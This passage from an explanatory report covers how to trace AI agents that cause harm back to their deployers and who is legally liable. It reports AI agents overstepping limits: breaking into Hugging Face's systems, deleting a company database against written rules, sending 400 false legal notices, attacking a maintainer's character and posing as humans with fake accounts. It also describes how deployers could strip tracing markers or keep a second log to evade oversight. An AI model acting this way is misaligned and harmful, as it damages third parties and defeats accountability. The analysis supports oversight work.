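The company that runs the model often has a fuller record, because most agents send every request to that company's computers under a paying account. But it may not keep the record for long. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements to store nothing by default. The false tip to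 the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days. If a customer's agent had sent it under the 30-day rule, the record could have been deleted six weeks before anyone looked for it.

A court can order a company to keep records it would otherwise delete. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted, because news publishers wanted them as evidence in a copyright lawsuit. OpenAI was the defendant, so the publishers knew whose records they needed. A victim who does not know which model an agent uses may not find out before the records are deleted.

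In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 also generally prevents email and messaging services from giving the contents of messages to a private litigant, though they may reveal who held the account. It is unclear how far the Act protects text sent to an AI model. Where it does, the victim could still learn the deployer's name from the provider and then demand the contents from the deployer.

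Once the victim knows who deployed the agent, they can sue and compel the deployer to disclose the agent's instructions, permissions and logs. A home user may have deleted them by then. American courts can assume that deliberately destroyed records were unfavourable to the person who destroyed them, but only if that person already had a duty to keep them for a lawsuit.

### Finding the right session

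Even a cooperative provider may struggle to match an outside complaint to one of its sessions. When OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face detected and contained the attack while OpenAI separately noticed something odd in its tests. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) points out that Hugging Face could not tell from the attack traffic which company to contact. The source became clear only when the two investigations connected.

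Their solution is to plant a marker where the agent will read it. The police or a platform's abuse team might put an unusual reference code in a message to the agent, note the time, and ask each provider to search its logs for that code around that time. The provider could then warn or suspend the account, or reveal its owner in response to a court order. In the tests, searches recovered every code planted in conversations and in the servers' responses to a hacking agent. Codes on web pages were sometimes lost when software condensed the page before the model read it.

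A deployer who wants to hide can rewrite incoming text to remove such codes. Chocron and colleagues therefore also tested markers made of ordinary traits, such as a caller's mood or a page's layout. The provider reports a match if a session contains at least a set number of the planted traits. With five traits planted and three required, this method found 96.4% of marked conversations but also wrongly matched 1.5% of unmarked ones. With 10,000 conversations under way at the time, that would mean about 150 false matches, so a match is a reason to investigate, not proof. A deployer who knew the full list of possible traits and rewrote them cut the success rate to 19.2%. Planting nine traits made evasion harder, and the rewriting also removed 28% of the names in the messages, which would make the agent worse at its job.

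The method works best while an agent is still active, but it might help afterwards too. Any long enough passage that the agent read can serve as a marker if no other session contained it at the time. Searching for Shambaugh's comment closing the pull request might have identified the account behind MJ Rathbun, if the agent ran on a hosted model and the provider had agreed to search its logs. None of the tests used a provider's real customer logs. Only authorised bodies can request a search, so a victim would first have to persuade one to act.

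### Why agents are hard to count

Even with complete logs, it may be unclear how many agents took part. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical homeowner in 2030 who accepts an AI assistant's offer to speed up the internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself. They consult a service built on another company's model, send out cheap agents based on the open model Qwen, and coordinate with the Alexa device that runs the house. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The Qwen agents no longer exist. A particular build of Claude appears in the logs, but nobody admits to running it.

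The 17 copies could count as one agent, because they started out identical, or as 17, because each had its own task. A copy may include only the model, or its instructions and conversation too. If copies share a memory file, a note that one saves can affect what another does a week later. The provider can also replace the model an agent runs on without changing the agent's name or notes, so investigators who test the agent after an incident may be testing a different model. Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to give the exact version for this reason.

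For many victims, it doesn't matter how many agents were involved. If the invoice agent had started one helper to look up prices and another to send emails, the firm would have deployed both. Tracing the harm is harder when the agents belong to different people, as in the homeowner's case, because each owner can blame an agent that somebody else ran.

### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues distinguish thin identity from thick identity. Thin identity ties each action to a human who may have to answer for it, without requiring anyone to decide whether 17 copies are one agent. Thick identity sorts the AI systems themselves into lasting units, each with stable and coherent goals, so that the law can penalize the right one.

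They think thick identity is necessary because deployers cannot watch everything their agents do, just as employers cannot watch every employee. The law punishes employees as well as employers, and they want it to be able to penalise agents too. They give the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as either of them succeeds, the law has to punish both. Penalising one copy of an agent could fail as a deterrent for the same reasons.

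Their answer to both problems is a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. Humans would own it and AI agents would run it. It could hold money, make contracts and be sued. The agent in charge would have a master key and could use it to give other agents limited permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100. Banks and other businesses would check these permissions against a national register. This would provide thin identity, because anything signed with the company's credentials would legally be the company's act, even if a helper agent had ignored its instructions, and investigators could follow the signatures back to the human owner.

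Thick identity is supposed to arise without anyone measuring an agent's goals. Agents need money and computing power to achieve anything, and the company would own both. An agent with the master key would therefore share control only with agents that had the same goals. Companies whose agents chose badly would run out of money, and the survivors would behave like a single agent.

The thin part of this plan relies on cryptographic keys, which websites already use to prove their identity. A register could link keys to owners even if no AI ever ran a company. The thick part depends on a prediction about how agents would behave once they had something to lose. Arbel and colleagues offer a simulation in which language models respond to changing legal incentives. But the agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 often continued despite signs that real people were involved, and nobody has tested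 whether the threat of a fine would have stopped them.

Owners of an A-corp would normally lose no more than they had invested. The customer who lost a $200,000 contract might identify the company immediately but find that it has no money, which is the danger Zucca saw in cheap AI entities. Arbel and colleagues reply that the cost of registering and funding each company would discourage owners from creating thousands of them. Courts could also make owners pay personally if they had given a company too little money. This protects victims only if the required sum reflects the harm an agent can do.

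### Identifiers and signed permission

Other proposals would identify agents without putting them inside companies. A version number can't identify an individual agent, because every agent from the same release shares it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) classifies such labels as partial identifiers and prefers cryptographic ones, which are unique without a central issuer. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* describes a scheme in which an identifier could also link an agent to any helpers it starts.

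An identifier shows which agent acted but not necessarily for whom. According to *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), a third party should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for the specific action. Digital signatures can do this. The person uses a private key to sign a statement of what the agent may do, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but no one can forge it without the private key. The invoice firm could sign a permission to send payment reminders until 30 June. A customer's email system could then reject a notice of default, or any message sent after that date.

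Payment systems already have ways to trace an agent's actions. *Provable Authority* (2026) explains that Google's Agent Payments Protocol turns a user's authorisation into a signed mandate tied to the contents of the transaction, and that Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets merchants verify agents. Verification is more fragile in long chains of agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a formal result that a single unverifiable agent undermines verification of every agent after it.

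A valid signature proves that someone used a key, but not that the key's owner wanted the result. The token the PocketOS agent used would lead an investigator to the right company but could not show whether anyone there had asked for the deletion.

Few agents identified themselves reliably at the end of 2025. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information about 30 prominent agents and found no documentation that 21 of them disclosed by default that they were AI. Seven published stable labels and network addresses that let websites recognise them. Six used labels like the Chrome browser's, so their visits looked like a person's. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* judged it too early to tell whether identity schemes would be effective or practical on a large scale.

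### What an action log must hold

Identifying the deployer does not show whether the deployer asked for the harmful step. A log can help show this if it records the model's inputs as well as the agent's actions. The table applies this to the invoice case.

| Question | What the log needs | What it might show in the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Did a person request the step? | Standing instructions and requests, with authors and times | A request to reduce unpaid invoices, but none for notices of default |
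| Did the idea come from outside? | Emails, web pages and files the model read | An order hidden in a customer's email, or none |
| Was the instruction still valid? | Old versions of saved notes, and any cancellations | The spring price list and the date the firm withdrew it |
| Did a person approve the step? | Who approved it, when, and what they saw | No approval |
| What happened? | The proposed action, any checks on it, the command that ran and its result | 400 emails sent |
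| Did another agent ask for it? | That agent's identity and the authority it passed on | The main agent told a helper to send the emails |

No proposal covers all of this equally well. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) records eight things about each action, including the check it passed, any human approval and any agent that requested it. None of the eight is specifically for the deployer's original instructions, which a court would most want to see. Ezell and colleagues include both the user's requests and the standing instructions.

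The two papers also disagree about whether to keep the model's written reasoning. Ezell and colleagues would keep it because it can reveal a false assumption or a plan to cheat, though they accept that it doesn't always reflect how the model decided. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out, partly for privacy and partly because providers may forbid customers to log it. The model's inputs matter more than its reasoning for telling whether the agent followed an order or made its own choice. If nothing the model received called for notices of default, the agent chose them, whatever reasons it wrote down.

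The log also has to be hard to alter, since the deployer who keeps it may be the defendant. Bindschaedler and colleagues use hashes, which are short codes computed from data. Even a slight change to the data produces a different hash. Each entry contains the hash of the one before it, so anyone who edits, deletes or reorders earlier entries breaks the chain. No later entry protects the last one, so the recorder also computes a hash for every batch of 100 entries, combines it with the previous batch's hash, and publishes the result on a blockchain, a public record that no single company controls.

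A deployer could keep two internally consistent versions of the log and show the court the more flattering one. Publishing the hashes guards against this, because only one version would match them. In tests, mostly on simulated work, the full system caught every alteration. Publishing the hashes for 100,000 actions would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost network.

The system cannot prove that the log is complete, because an action or instruction that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry. A deployer can point out that the log contains no order for the harmful act, but this is weaker evidence when someone might have given the order through another channel. Hashes also cannot ensure that an entry is true if someone has taken over the computer that writes it.

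Ordinary practice falls well short of this. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents log to a simple file that a malicious tool can overwrite. In the index by Staufer and colleagues, 10 of the 30 agents offered users detailed records of their actions, and six offered only summaries of their reasoning. Those figures come from public documentation, so some companies may keep better records internally. Legal duties to keep logs may not solve the problem, because *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) warns that a six-month minimum retention period may expire before anyone notices a slow attack.

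### Privacy, false identities and models run at home

A complete log of an assistant's work may contain its user's emails, purchases and medical questions. Ezell and colleagues propose removing sensitive details from incident reports and giving investigators fuller logs only when needed. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry separately, so an auditor who needs three entries out of a thousand can receive three keys. But someone who obtains the key to a whole batch, perhaps through a subpoena, can still read everything in it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes showing an affected person only the action that involved them, the claimed basis for that action, the provider responsible and the available remedy.

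Attackers could use identifiers to target particular agents and their users. Arbel and colleagues compare their proposed credentials to credit cards. A merchant can check that a card is valid, but the bank normally reveals the cardholder's details only under legal process. The comparison doesn't fit well with their plan to make changes in A-corp ownership public, since a merchant might then be able to look up the owner.

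False identities are a problem for any scheme that relies on agents to identify themselves. Signatures make it harder to impersonate another agent, and Arbel and colleagues propose penalties for fraudulent credentials and liability for businesses that fail to check them. But an agent that poses as a human, as AISI's test agent did with its fake accounts, doesn't need an agent's credential. To catch such agents, platforms might have to verify their human users too, and many people would then lose their anonymity.

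Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model themselves. No provider has a log of such an agent, so Chocron and colleagues exclude it from their method. They point out that most capable agents still use hosted models, even when the deployer is malicious. To discourage the rest, Arbel and colleagues would require businesses to refuse unregistered agents. That could stop an agent that needs to buy something, but would do little about one that only posts insults. Its owner still needs an internet connection and probably an account somewhere, so a victim who can afford the court orders may be able to find them without a model provider's help.

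## The deployer's responsibility for what its agent does

Once a victim has traced an agent to its deployer, the deployer may respond that nobody there asked for the harmful act. Whether that excuse works depends on how the law connects the act to the deployer. A court can treat the agent as a tool, which makes its act the deployer's own. It can apply the rules for employees and other human representatives by analogy. It can also examine whether the deployer itself was careless in choosing, instructing, equipping or supervising the agent.

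### The agent as a tool

The American Law Institute took the first approach in its 2006 Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American law on people who act for others. In a comment, the Institute described computer programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them, even when a program malfunctions in a way its user did not anticipate. On this view, the invoice firm sent the notices of default because its software sent them, even though the firm never asked for them.

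American courts reasoned similarly long before AI agents existed. In State Farm v. Bockhorst (1972), a federal appeals court held an insurer to a policy that its computer had mistakenly reinstated after the driver's accident. The court blamed the insurer's staff, because the computer had only followed their instructions. The Restatement's reasoning is a better fit for an agent that picks its own steps.

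Treating an agent's act as the deployer's own establishes who acted, but not whether the act was wrongful. A driver whose brakes fail without warning has still hit the car in front, but she normally owes nothing if she maintained her car properly. Where liability depends on carelessness, a court that treats the agent as a tool must still examine what the deployer did beforehand. Treating the agent this way helps a victim most under rules that do not require fault, such as those on breach of contract.

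### The FTC chairman's position

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency. He endorsed the tool view at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," he said, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, calls this the clearest message yet from an administration official on liability for autonomous agents. Ferguson also said this was not the time for new laws.

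Brinsa (2026) reports in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that Ferguson also said that when AI companies had claimed a system slipped out of human control, audit trails later showed it doing what it had been told. That is not true of every incident. The PocketOS agent broke its written rules when it deleted the company's database, although Brinsa points out that it never exceeded its access. A more defensible version of Ferguson's view is that companies give agents the power to do harm, even when they don't order it.

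His remarks are not law. The FTC enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive commercial practices, generally without having to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. On 30 September an FTC spokesperson confirmed an investigation of AI companies, according to Associated Press' *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026). The investigation reportedly covers the safety controls on agents and incidents in which agents operated outside their sandboxes.

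As a commissioner in 2024, Ferguson dissented from the FTC's case against Rytr, whose AI writing service could generate fake customer reviews. He would have held the provider responsible only if it knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use the service to break the law. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025. Under Ferguson's standard, a business whose agent deceives customers faces more legal risk than the company that supplied a general-purpose model.

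An FTC case may do little for the victim. Individuals cannot sue under the FTC Act, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision took away the agency's main way of getting money back for consumers. The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules to keep AI safe, but Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that experts doubt whether existing US law covers rogue agents.

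### Contracts nobody asked for

The tool view is best established in contract law. Every American state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action, or respond to electronic records, without human review. Two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". The drafters had conventional programs in mind, but they expected that AI might one day let programs act autonomously, and suggested that courts could then interpret the definition to take this into account.

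A deployer therefore cannot escape a purchase merely because no person saw it. But the Act does not make every purchase binding. It attributes an electronic record to a person only if the record was that person's act, possibly through a program, and leaves most other questions to ordinary contract law.

Suppose an office tells its agent to keep printer paper in stock. The office usually orders 40 boxes, and one day the agent orders 60. The office would probably have to pay, because contract law generally goes by what the seller could reasonably believe, not by what the buyer privately wanted. If the agent orders 4,000 boxes, the seller has reason to suspect an error, and American courts can then release a mistaken buyer. The office would still have to explain what its mistake was, since nobody there had any belief about the order. It could say it wrongly believed the agent would buy normal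 quantities, but a court might answer that the office took that risk by letting the agent order without a limit.

If the seller is using software too, no person on either side notices the odd quantity. Singapore's Court of Appeal dealt with a similar problem in Quoine v. B2C2 (2020). After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, trading software sold one currency for another at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange reversed the trades. The exchange argued that the trades were void for mistake, so the judges asked what the programmer of the software that profited had known. He had not known that anyone would trade at that price by mistake, and the majority held that the exchange had broken its contract.

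The majority relied on the software being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. It could therefore treat the programmer's state of mind as the relevant one. Nobody plans a language model's purchases in that way, so a court might instead look at what the deployer knew when it set the agent's spending limits, or what it learned before the goods arrived.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act's rule on mistakes protects people who deal with somebody else's program, but not a deployer whose own agent made the error. For example, a shopper who types 100 instead of 10 can cancel the order if the website gave her no chance to correct the error, provided she reports it promptly, returns any goods she received and has not benefited from them.

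### Rules for human agents

A court could also compare the AI agent to a person who acts for someone else. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expects American courts to ask whether the deployer authorised the conduct, using the categories they already apply to human agents. Since software cannot consent to act for someone else, the rules for human agents would apply only by analogy. The table lists the main rules and what they could mean for an unrequested action.

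| Rule | When the principal answers for a human agent | Effect when nobody requested the act |
|---|---|---|
| Express authority | The principal told the agent it could act | Rarely applies, unless a setting or permission covers the act |
| Implied authority | The task or past practice shows that the agent could act | Covers steps that normally go with the task |
| Apparent authority | The principal's conduct led an outsider reasonably to believe that the agent had authority | Can apply even if the deployer had privately forbidden the act |
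| Ratification | The principal learned the facts and accepted the act afterwards | Can supply the missing authority |
| Scope of employment | An employee committed a wrong in the course of the job | Covers many acts the employer did not order |

If a user repeatedly lets an agent do one kind of task without stepping in, Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz would treat that as possible evidence of implied authority. MJ Rathbun's deployer usually told the agent to answer comments without asking. That instruction seems to authorize a reply to a maintainer, but it is much less clear that it authorizes an attack on his character.

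Apparent authority has to come from something the principal did. A business that puts an agent on its website invites customers to treat the agent's statements as the business's own, and the Canadian tribunal reasoned similarly about Air Canada's chatbot. An agent doesn't create apparent authority just by telling a stranger it has permission. The rule is little help to victims like Shambaugh, who never relied on anyone's authority.

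A principal can ratify an agent's act only if the principal knows what happened or knowingly goes ahead without finding out. Keeping money that an agent obtained is strong evidence of acceptance. Leaving an agent running after a complaint is weaker evidence, because the deployer may not have understood the complaint or may have been slow to act.

Employers can be liable for acts they did not order. In Limpus v. London General Omnibus (1862), a bus driver blocked a rival's bus and overturned it, although his employer had expressly forbidden drivers to obstruct other buses. The company was still liable because he was doing his job, though badly. By analogy, a deployer could not escape liability just by showing that its written instructions prohibited what the agent did.

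The main exception is for employees who pursue purposes of their own. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not vicariously liable for an employee who had leaked the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues, because he was pursuing a grudge against the company. An AI agent will seldom fit this exception. Even when Alice's agent broke into the cloud company's servers, it was trying to get her into a class. A deployer could invoke the exception more plausibly if an outsider had planted an instruction that made the agent serve the outsider's purpose.

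### Whether vicarious liability needs a human wrongdoer

Clifford Chance's *Who's Responsible for Agentic AI?* rejects the employment analogy because vicarious liability "fails by definition" without a human agent. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce raised the same objection for England and Wales, reasoning that software cannot commit a wrong for which the deployer could be vicariously liable.

Courts have at least accepted that an employer can be liable even when the victim cannot sue the employee. In Broom v. Morgan (1953), a woman fell through a trapdoor that her husband had carelessly left open at the pub where they both worked. The law then barred wives from suing their husbands for such injuries, but the Court of Appeal still held the employer liable. The case weakens the objection but does not defeat it, because a human being had still been careless.

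Daniel Gervais of Vanderbilt University and John Nay of Stanford's CodeX centre take the analogy further in a white paper described in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026). They separate an entity's legal status from the attribution of its conduct to others, and call the AI "the means of attribution, not its target." A company has no mind, but courts attribute its employees' knowledge and intentions to it. Gervais and Nay would similarly attribute an AI system's conduct to people or companies without making the system a legal person.

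They suggest five factors for deciding whether to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose:

- how far the system went beyond what a human directed
- whether it kept pursuing a goal despite obstacles
- whether its design encouraged people to rely on it
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- where it was used, including whether it dealt with vulnerable people

The invoice agent would satisfy the first factor, since the firm never directed it to threaten anyone. But Lee and colleagues stress that these factors are not an established legal test. The comparison with companies is also imperfect, because when a court attributes knowledge to a company, some person usually had that knowledge, whereas nobody at the invoice firm had thought of sending notices of default. And the conduct could be attributed to developers, integrators, deployers or users, so a victim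 would need a further rule to know which of them should pay.

A simpler argument for extending the analogy is that a firm should not escape liability by replacing a clerk with software that makes the same mistake. In 2019, an expert group advising the European Commission proposed that anyone who uses autonomous technology in place of a human helper should be as liable for it as for the helper. The technology would have to perform as well as the law expects of a person or, once it outperforms people, as well as comparable technology. This test would give courts a way to judge software without asking whether it was careless, but the EU has not enacted the proposal.

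Clifford Chance and the taskforce probably describe current English law correctly. But their objection does not rule out two other ways to hold a deployer liable. A contract can bind the deployer even when no human has done wrong, and a victim can sue over the deployer's own carelessness.

### A software company as the employer's agent

An American court has accepted an agency argument in a case about AI, but the agent is a company. Derek Mobley applied for jobs at many employers that screened applicants with Workday's software. According to Chang (2026), every employer rejected him, often within minutes and often before anyone there had opened his file. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

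American employment discrimination laws apply mainly to employers, but their definitions of "employer" include an employer's agents. In July 2024 the federal district court in northern California allowed much of Mobley's case to continue on that basis. The judge found it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates to Workday. According to the law firm Akin, the ruling relied heavily on how much decision-making authority Workday's AI had.

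The theory in the Workday case is that Workday, a legal person that can consent and pay damages, acted as the employers' agent through its software. The theory therefore avoids the objection about human wrongdoers. Some commentary treats the case as authority for calling AI tools agents, but the theory doesn't show that an AI system can be an agent in law.

Mobley alleges disparate impact, which means that a practice disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended it to. He does not have to show that anyone told the software to reject older or Black applicants, so a deployer facing this kind of claim cannot defend itself by showing that nobody did.

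The case is still at an early stage, and the court has not decided whether Workday's software discriminated. On 16 May 2025 the court gave other applicants preliminary permission to join the age claim. An order of 6 March 2026 changed little, according to Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. In June the court ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). By 1 July Workday was asking for an immediate appeal on whether applicants can bring a disparate-impact claim under the federal age discrimination law (Mealey's, *Workday*, 2026).

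If Mobley wins, employers will still be responsible, and their applicants will have another company to sue. The argument is harder to use outside employment because it depends on statutes that expressly cover agents.

### The deployer's own carelessness

A victim who sues for negligence can avoid the debate about what an AI agent is, because the claim is that people made careless decisions before the harmful act. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expects courts to examine how a company selected its AI vendor, tested the agent, monitored its output and responded to incidents.

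A deployer cannot answer such a claim by saying that nobody requested the act. A vague instruction may even be part of what the deployer did wrong. Brinsa gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to resolve a customer's complaint and expects a draft reply. The employer had connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the software's maker had set the agent to send email without confirmation. If the agent sends out somebody's private information, the employer's decision about access explains the harm much better than the employee's request does.

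A deployer can also be careless in choosing an agent. A business would have to explain why it picked a model with one of the highest published cheating rates to work unsupervised. A home user could more reasonably say that they had never heard of such tests.

Lee and colleagues advise defendants to show how they limited an agent's authority and what controls were in place, since this will help them more than pointing to the agent's autonomy. The main weakness of negligence claims for victims is that a careful deployer may win on that evidence. If a court finds that Alice took reasonable care by telling her agent to ask first, the people whose identities were stolen recover nothing from her.

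The standard of reasonable care will also change. Deploying a fairly autonomous agent with little oversight may seem acceptable today but negligent in a few years, once better practices are common. The oversight duties that regulators are now writing should set out the details of good supervision, but a civil court can judge a deployer's precautions without waiting for those rules.

### California's bar on blaming the AI

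California law bars one version of the excuse that nobody asked the AI to act. Under section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue as a defence that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff", according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The legislature passed the provision in 2025 as Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

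The broad definition of AI covers machine-based systems with varying levels of autonomy that infer from their input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. An agent that sends email clearly qualifies. The word "used" means that deployers are covered too, including people who run agents at home.

But defendants can still raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and can offer evidence of the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". Comparative fault divides responsibility for a loss among those who contributed to it. A deployer could ask a jury to assign 40% of the blame to the agent's maker, for example, but probably not to the agent, because the agent is probably not a "person or entity".

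It may be hard to separate the forbidden argument from a permitted one. A deployer cannot argue that it is not liable because the agent decided to act by itself, but it can argue that it is not liable because no reasonable person would have expected an agent to act that way. It may cite the same log for either argument. To make the second, though, it must discuss what people knew about agents, which exposes it to evidence of earlier incidents and published tests.

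AB 316 stops a defendant from defeating a claim solely by arguing that the AI agent acted autonomously. Its legislative sponsor, Maggy Krell, called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), but its effect is probably more modest. Lee and colleagues point out that it does not create strict liability, and a plaintiff who alleges negligence must still prove it. If a deployer took every reasonable precaution, the bill gives the victim no new claim.

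### Agents that people run at home

Private individuals are the hardest deployers to fit into these rules. Courts justify employers' liability partly because a business profits from its employees' work and can spread the cost of accidents through prices or insurance. Someone who uses an agent to book classes and order groceries does neither. A parent may be a better comparison than an employer. In common-law countries, parents are not generally liable for everything their children do but can be liable for supervising them carelessly.

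A home user can be liable for negligence, but the law expects less technical knowledge from an ordinary person than from a company with an IT department. A home user who gave an agent a bank password and ignored its warnings would still be careless. MJ Rathbun's deployer knew enough to write the agent's character file and arrange for it to blog, so inexperience would be a less convincing defense.

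Unwanted purchases are a more likely problem for most households. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz says responsibility will depend on what authority the consumer delegated, what the setup led the seller to believe, and whether the agent's software asked for confirmation. The law is also unsettled on whether a consumer has agreed to a website's terms when only the agent saw them. In the EU, consumers can cancel many online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, so someone whose agent buys shoes unasked can usually send them back. The right does not cover plane tickets or hotel rooms for fixed dates, and the United States has no general equivalent for online purchases.

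A user's permission may not be enough to authorise an agent to use a website. In March 2026 a federal court in California temporarily barred Perplexity's Comet agent from shopping through its users' Amazon accounts. The users had told Comet to log in, but the court found that Amazon would probably succeed in showing that the access was unauthorised, because Amazon had not agreed to it. Perplexity's appeal was still pending when the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz described the case. The order was against the agent's maker, but under the court's reasoning, people can delegate only the access they are entitled to give.

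A victim with a good claim may still collect little from a private person. American home insurance typically covers liability for injury and property damage, which leaves out many of the losses agents cause. Victims of a private person's agent therefore have a strong reason to sue the developer instead.

### The invoice case

If the court treats the agent as a tool, the invoice firm counts as the sender of the 400 notices. A customer who paid an invented debt could demand a refund without proving carelessness, because the firm has no right to keep money paid by mistake. The customer who lost the $200,000 contract has a harder claim. It would need to show that the false notice broke its contract with the firm, and that both sides could have expected such a loss when they made that contract. If the firm knew its customer's clients checked for defaults, the customer has a good chance. If the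 contract covered only the sale and delivery of goods, the notice may not have broken any promise in it.

Under the rules for human agents, an agent told to reduce unpaid invoices has implied authority to send reminders, and arguably formal notices too. The notices came from the firm's email system, so a customer could reasonably take them as genuine. If the firm discovered the mistake but kept pressing even one customer to pay, it would probably have ratified the notice to that customer. The firm would be vicariously liable for a careless clerk, but a court would have to extend that rule to cover software, and an English court would probably refuse.

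Their best argument is that the firm was careless. It left a cancelled price list where the agent could find it, gave the agent all 400 addresses, and let it send messages without anyone reading the first few. Both wrong bills and lost work for a business falsely accused of default were foreseeable. The customer would still have to overcome the limits on claims for purely financial loss. Its existing relationship with the firm might help in England, but many American courts would tell it to rely on its contract.

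In California, the firm could not defend itself by saying that the agent chose to send the notices. It could argue that losing a $200,000 contract was an unforeseeable result of a billing error, or that the agent's maker should have required approval before the software sent a legal threat. The firm can recover the $30,000 cost of its own staff time only if someone else, most likely the maker, is liable for it.

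## The developer's responsibility: careless design and defective products

The invoice firm chose the task and the mailing list, but the developer decided whether the agent could send a legal notice without asking anyone. A customer who cannot collect enough from the firm may therefore sue the developer, and so may the firm, to recover its own $30,000. In negligence, either would have to prove a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation, and a kind of damage the law compensates. A product liability claim depends instead on whether the product was defective, although in the United States the two claims often rest on the same evidence.

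### Whether the developer owes a duty of care

In MacPherson v. Buick (1916), New York's highest court let a driver sue the manufacturer of his car over a defective wheel, even though he had bought the car from a dealer. Companies now owe a general duty to avoid carelessly injuring people or damaging their property. According to Lawfare, they owe it to everyone their activities foreseeably endanger. Their duty to avoid causing reputational or emotional harm is more limited, so someone like Shambaugh starts with a weaker claim than a person whose kitchen an agent sets on fire.

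American judges disagree about how much a duty should depend on foreseeability. Abungu (2026) reports in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that courts in Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider foreseeability when deciding whether a defendant owed a duty, while courts in most states still do. In many of those states, courts ask whether the defendant could foresee the particular plaintiff's injury. Judges decide whether there is a duty, so a judge who finds an agent's behaviour too strange to foresee can end the case before a jury hears it.

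Abungu wants judges to decide the question for whole categories of harm. A judge would accept that autonomous agents can injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse, and leave the details of the accident to the jury. Abungu argues that developers should not benefit in court from an agent's unpredictability, because it results from "abstraction choices", in which they give up direct control and easily understood designs for better performance.

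The argument is weakest where it relies on the developer's "choices", because nobody knows how to build an agent that is equally capable but predictable at every step. But a developer can still choose what the agent may do without approval, or decide not to sell it yet. The argument is strongest when a safer option was available. Abungu also limits the proposal to personal injury, so it would not help the customer who lost the $200,000 contract.

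In England and Wales, the answer may depend on the developer's place in the supply chain. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce gives the example of software that helps radiologists read scans. According to A&O Shearman, the software's developer may owe a duty if it should have known that errors were likely, hard for a radiologist to detect, and harmful. A duty is more likely if the developer has previously sent out updates to deal with such risks. According to Bristows, the taskforce thought in its draft statement that companies that train general-purpose models were unlikely to owe a duty when someone used the model for an unforeseeable purpose and a company further down the chain had not tested it enough.

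On this reasoning, the maker of the debt-collecting agent is a better defendant than the model developer. The maker knew that the software would send demands for money to people outside the firm, while the model developer may have known only that customers would use its model for office work.

### The chain of events or the kind of harm

A developer can nearly always say that it did not foresee the exact sequence of events. Nobody at the company that made the invoice agent imagined the combination of a March price list in a shared folder, 400 notices and a client who happened to check for defaults. Whether this matters depends on how precisely the law requires a developer to foresee events.

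Courts usually ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable. In the Scottish case of Hughes v. Lord Advocate (1963), Post Office workers left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that badly burned him. The House of Lords held the employer liable because burns from the lamps were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

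But lawyers can argue over what counts as the same kind. A year later, in Doughty v. Turner, a factory worker knocked an asbestos cement cover into a vat of molten chemicals. The heat set off an unexpected chemical reaction, and the liquid erupted and burned another worker. The Court of Appeal rejected the claim because it treated an eruption as a different danger from a splash, although either would have caused burns.

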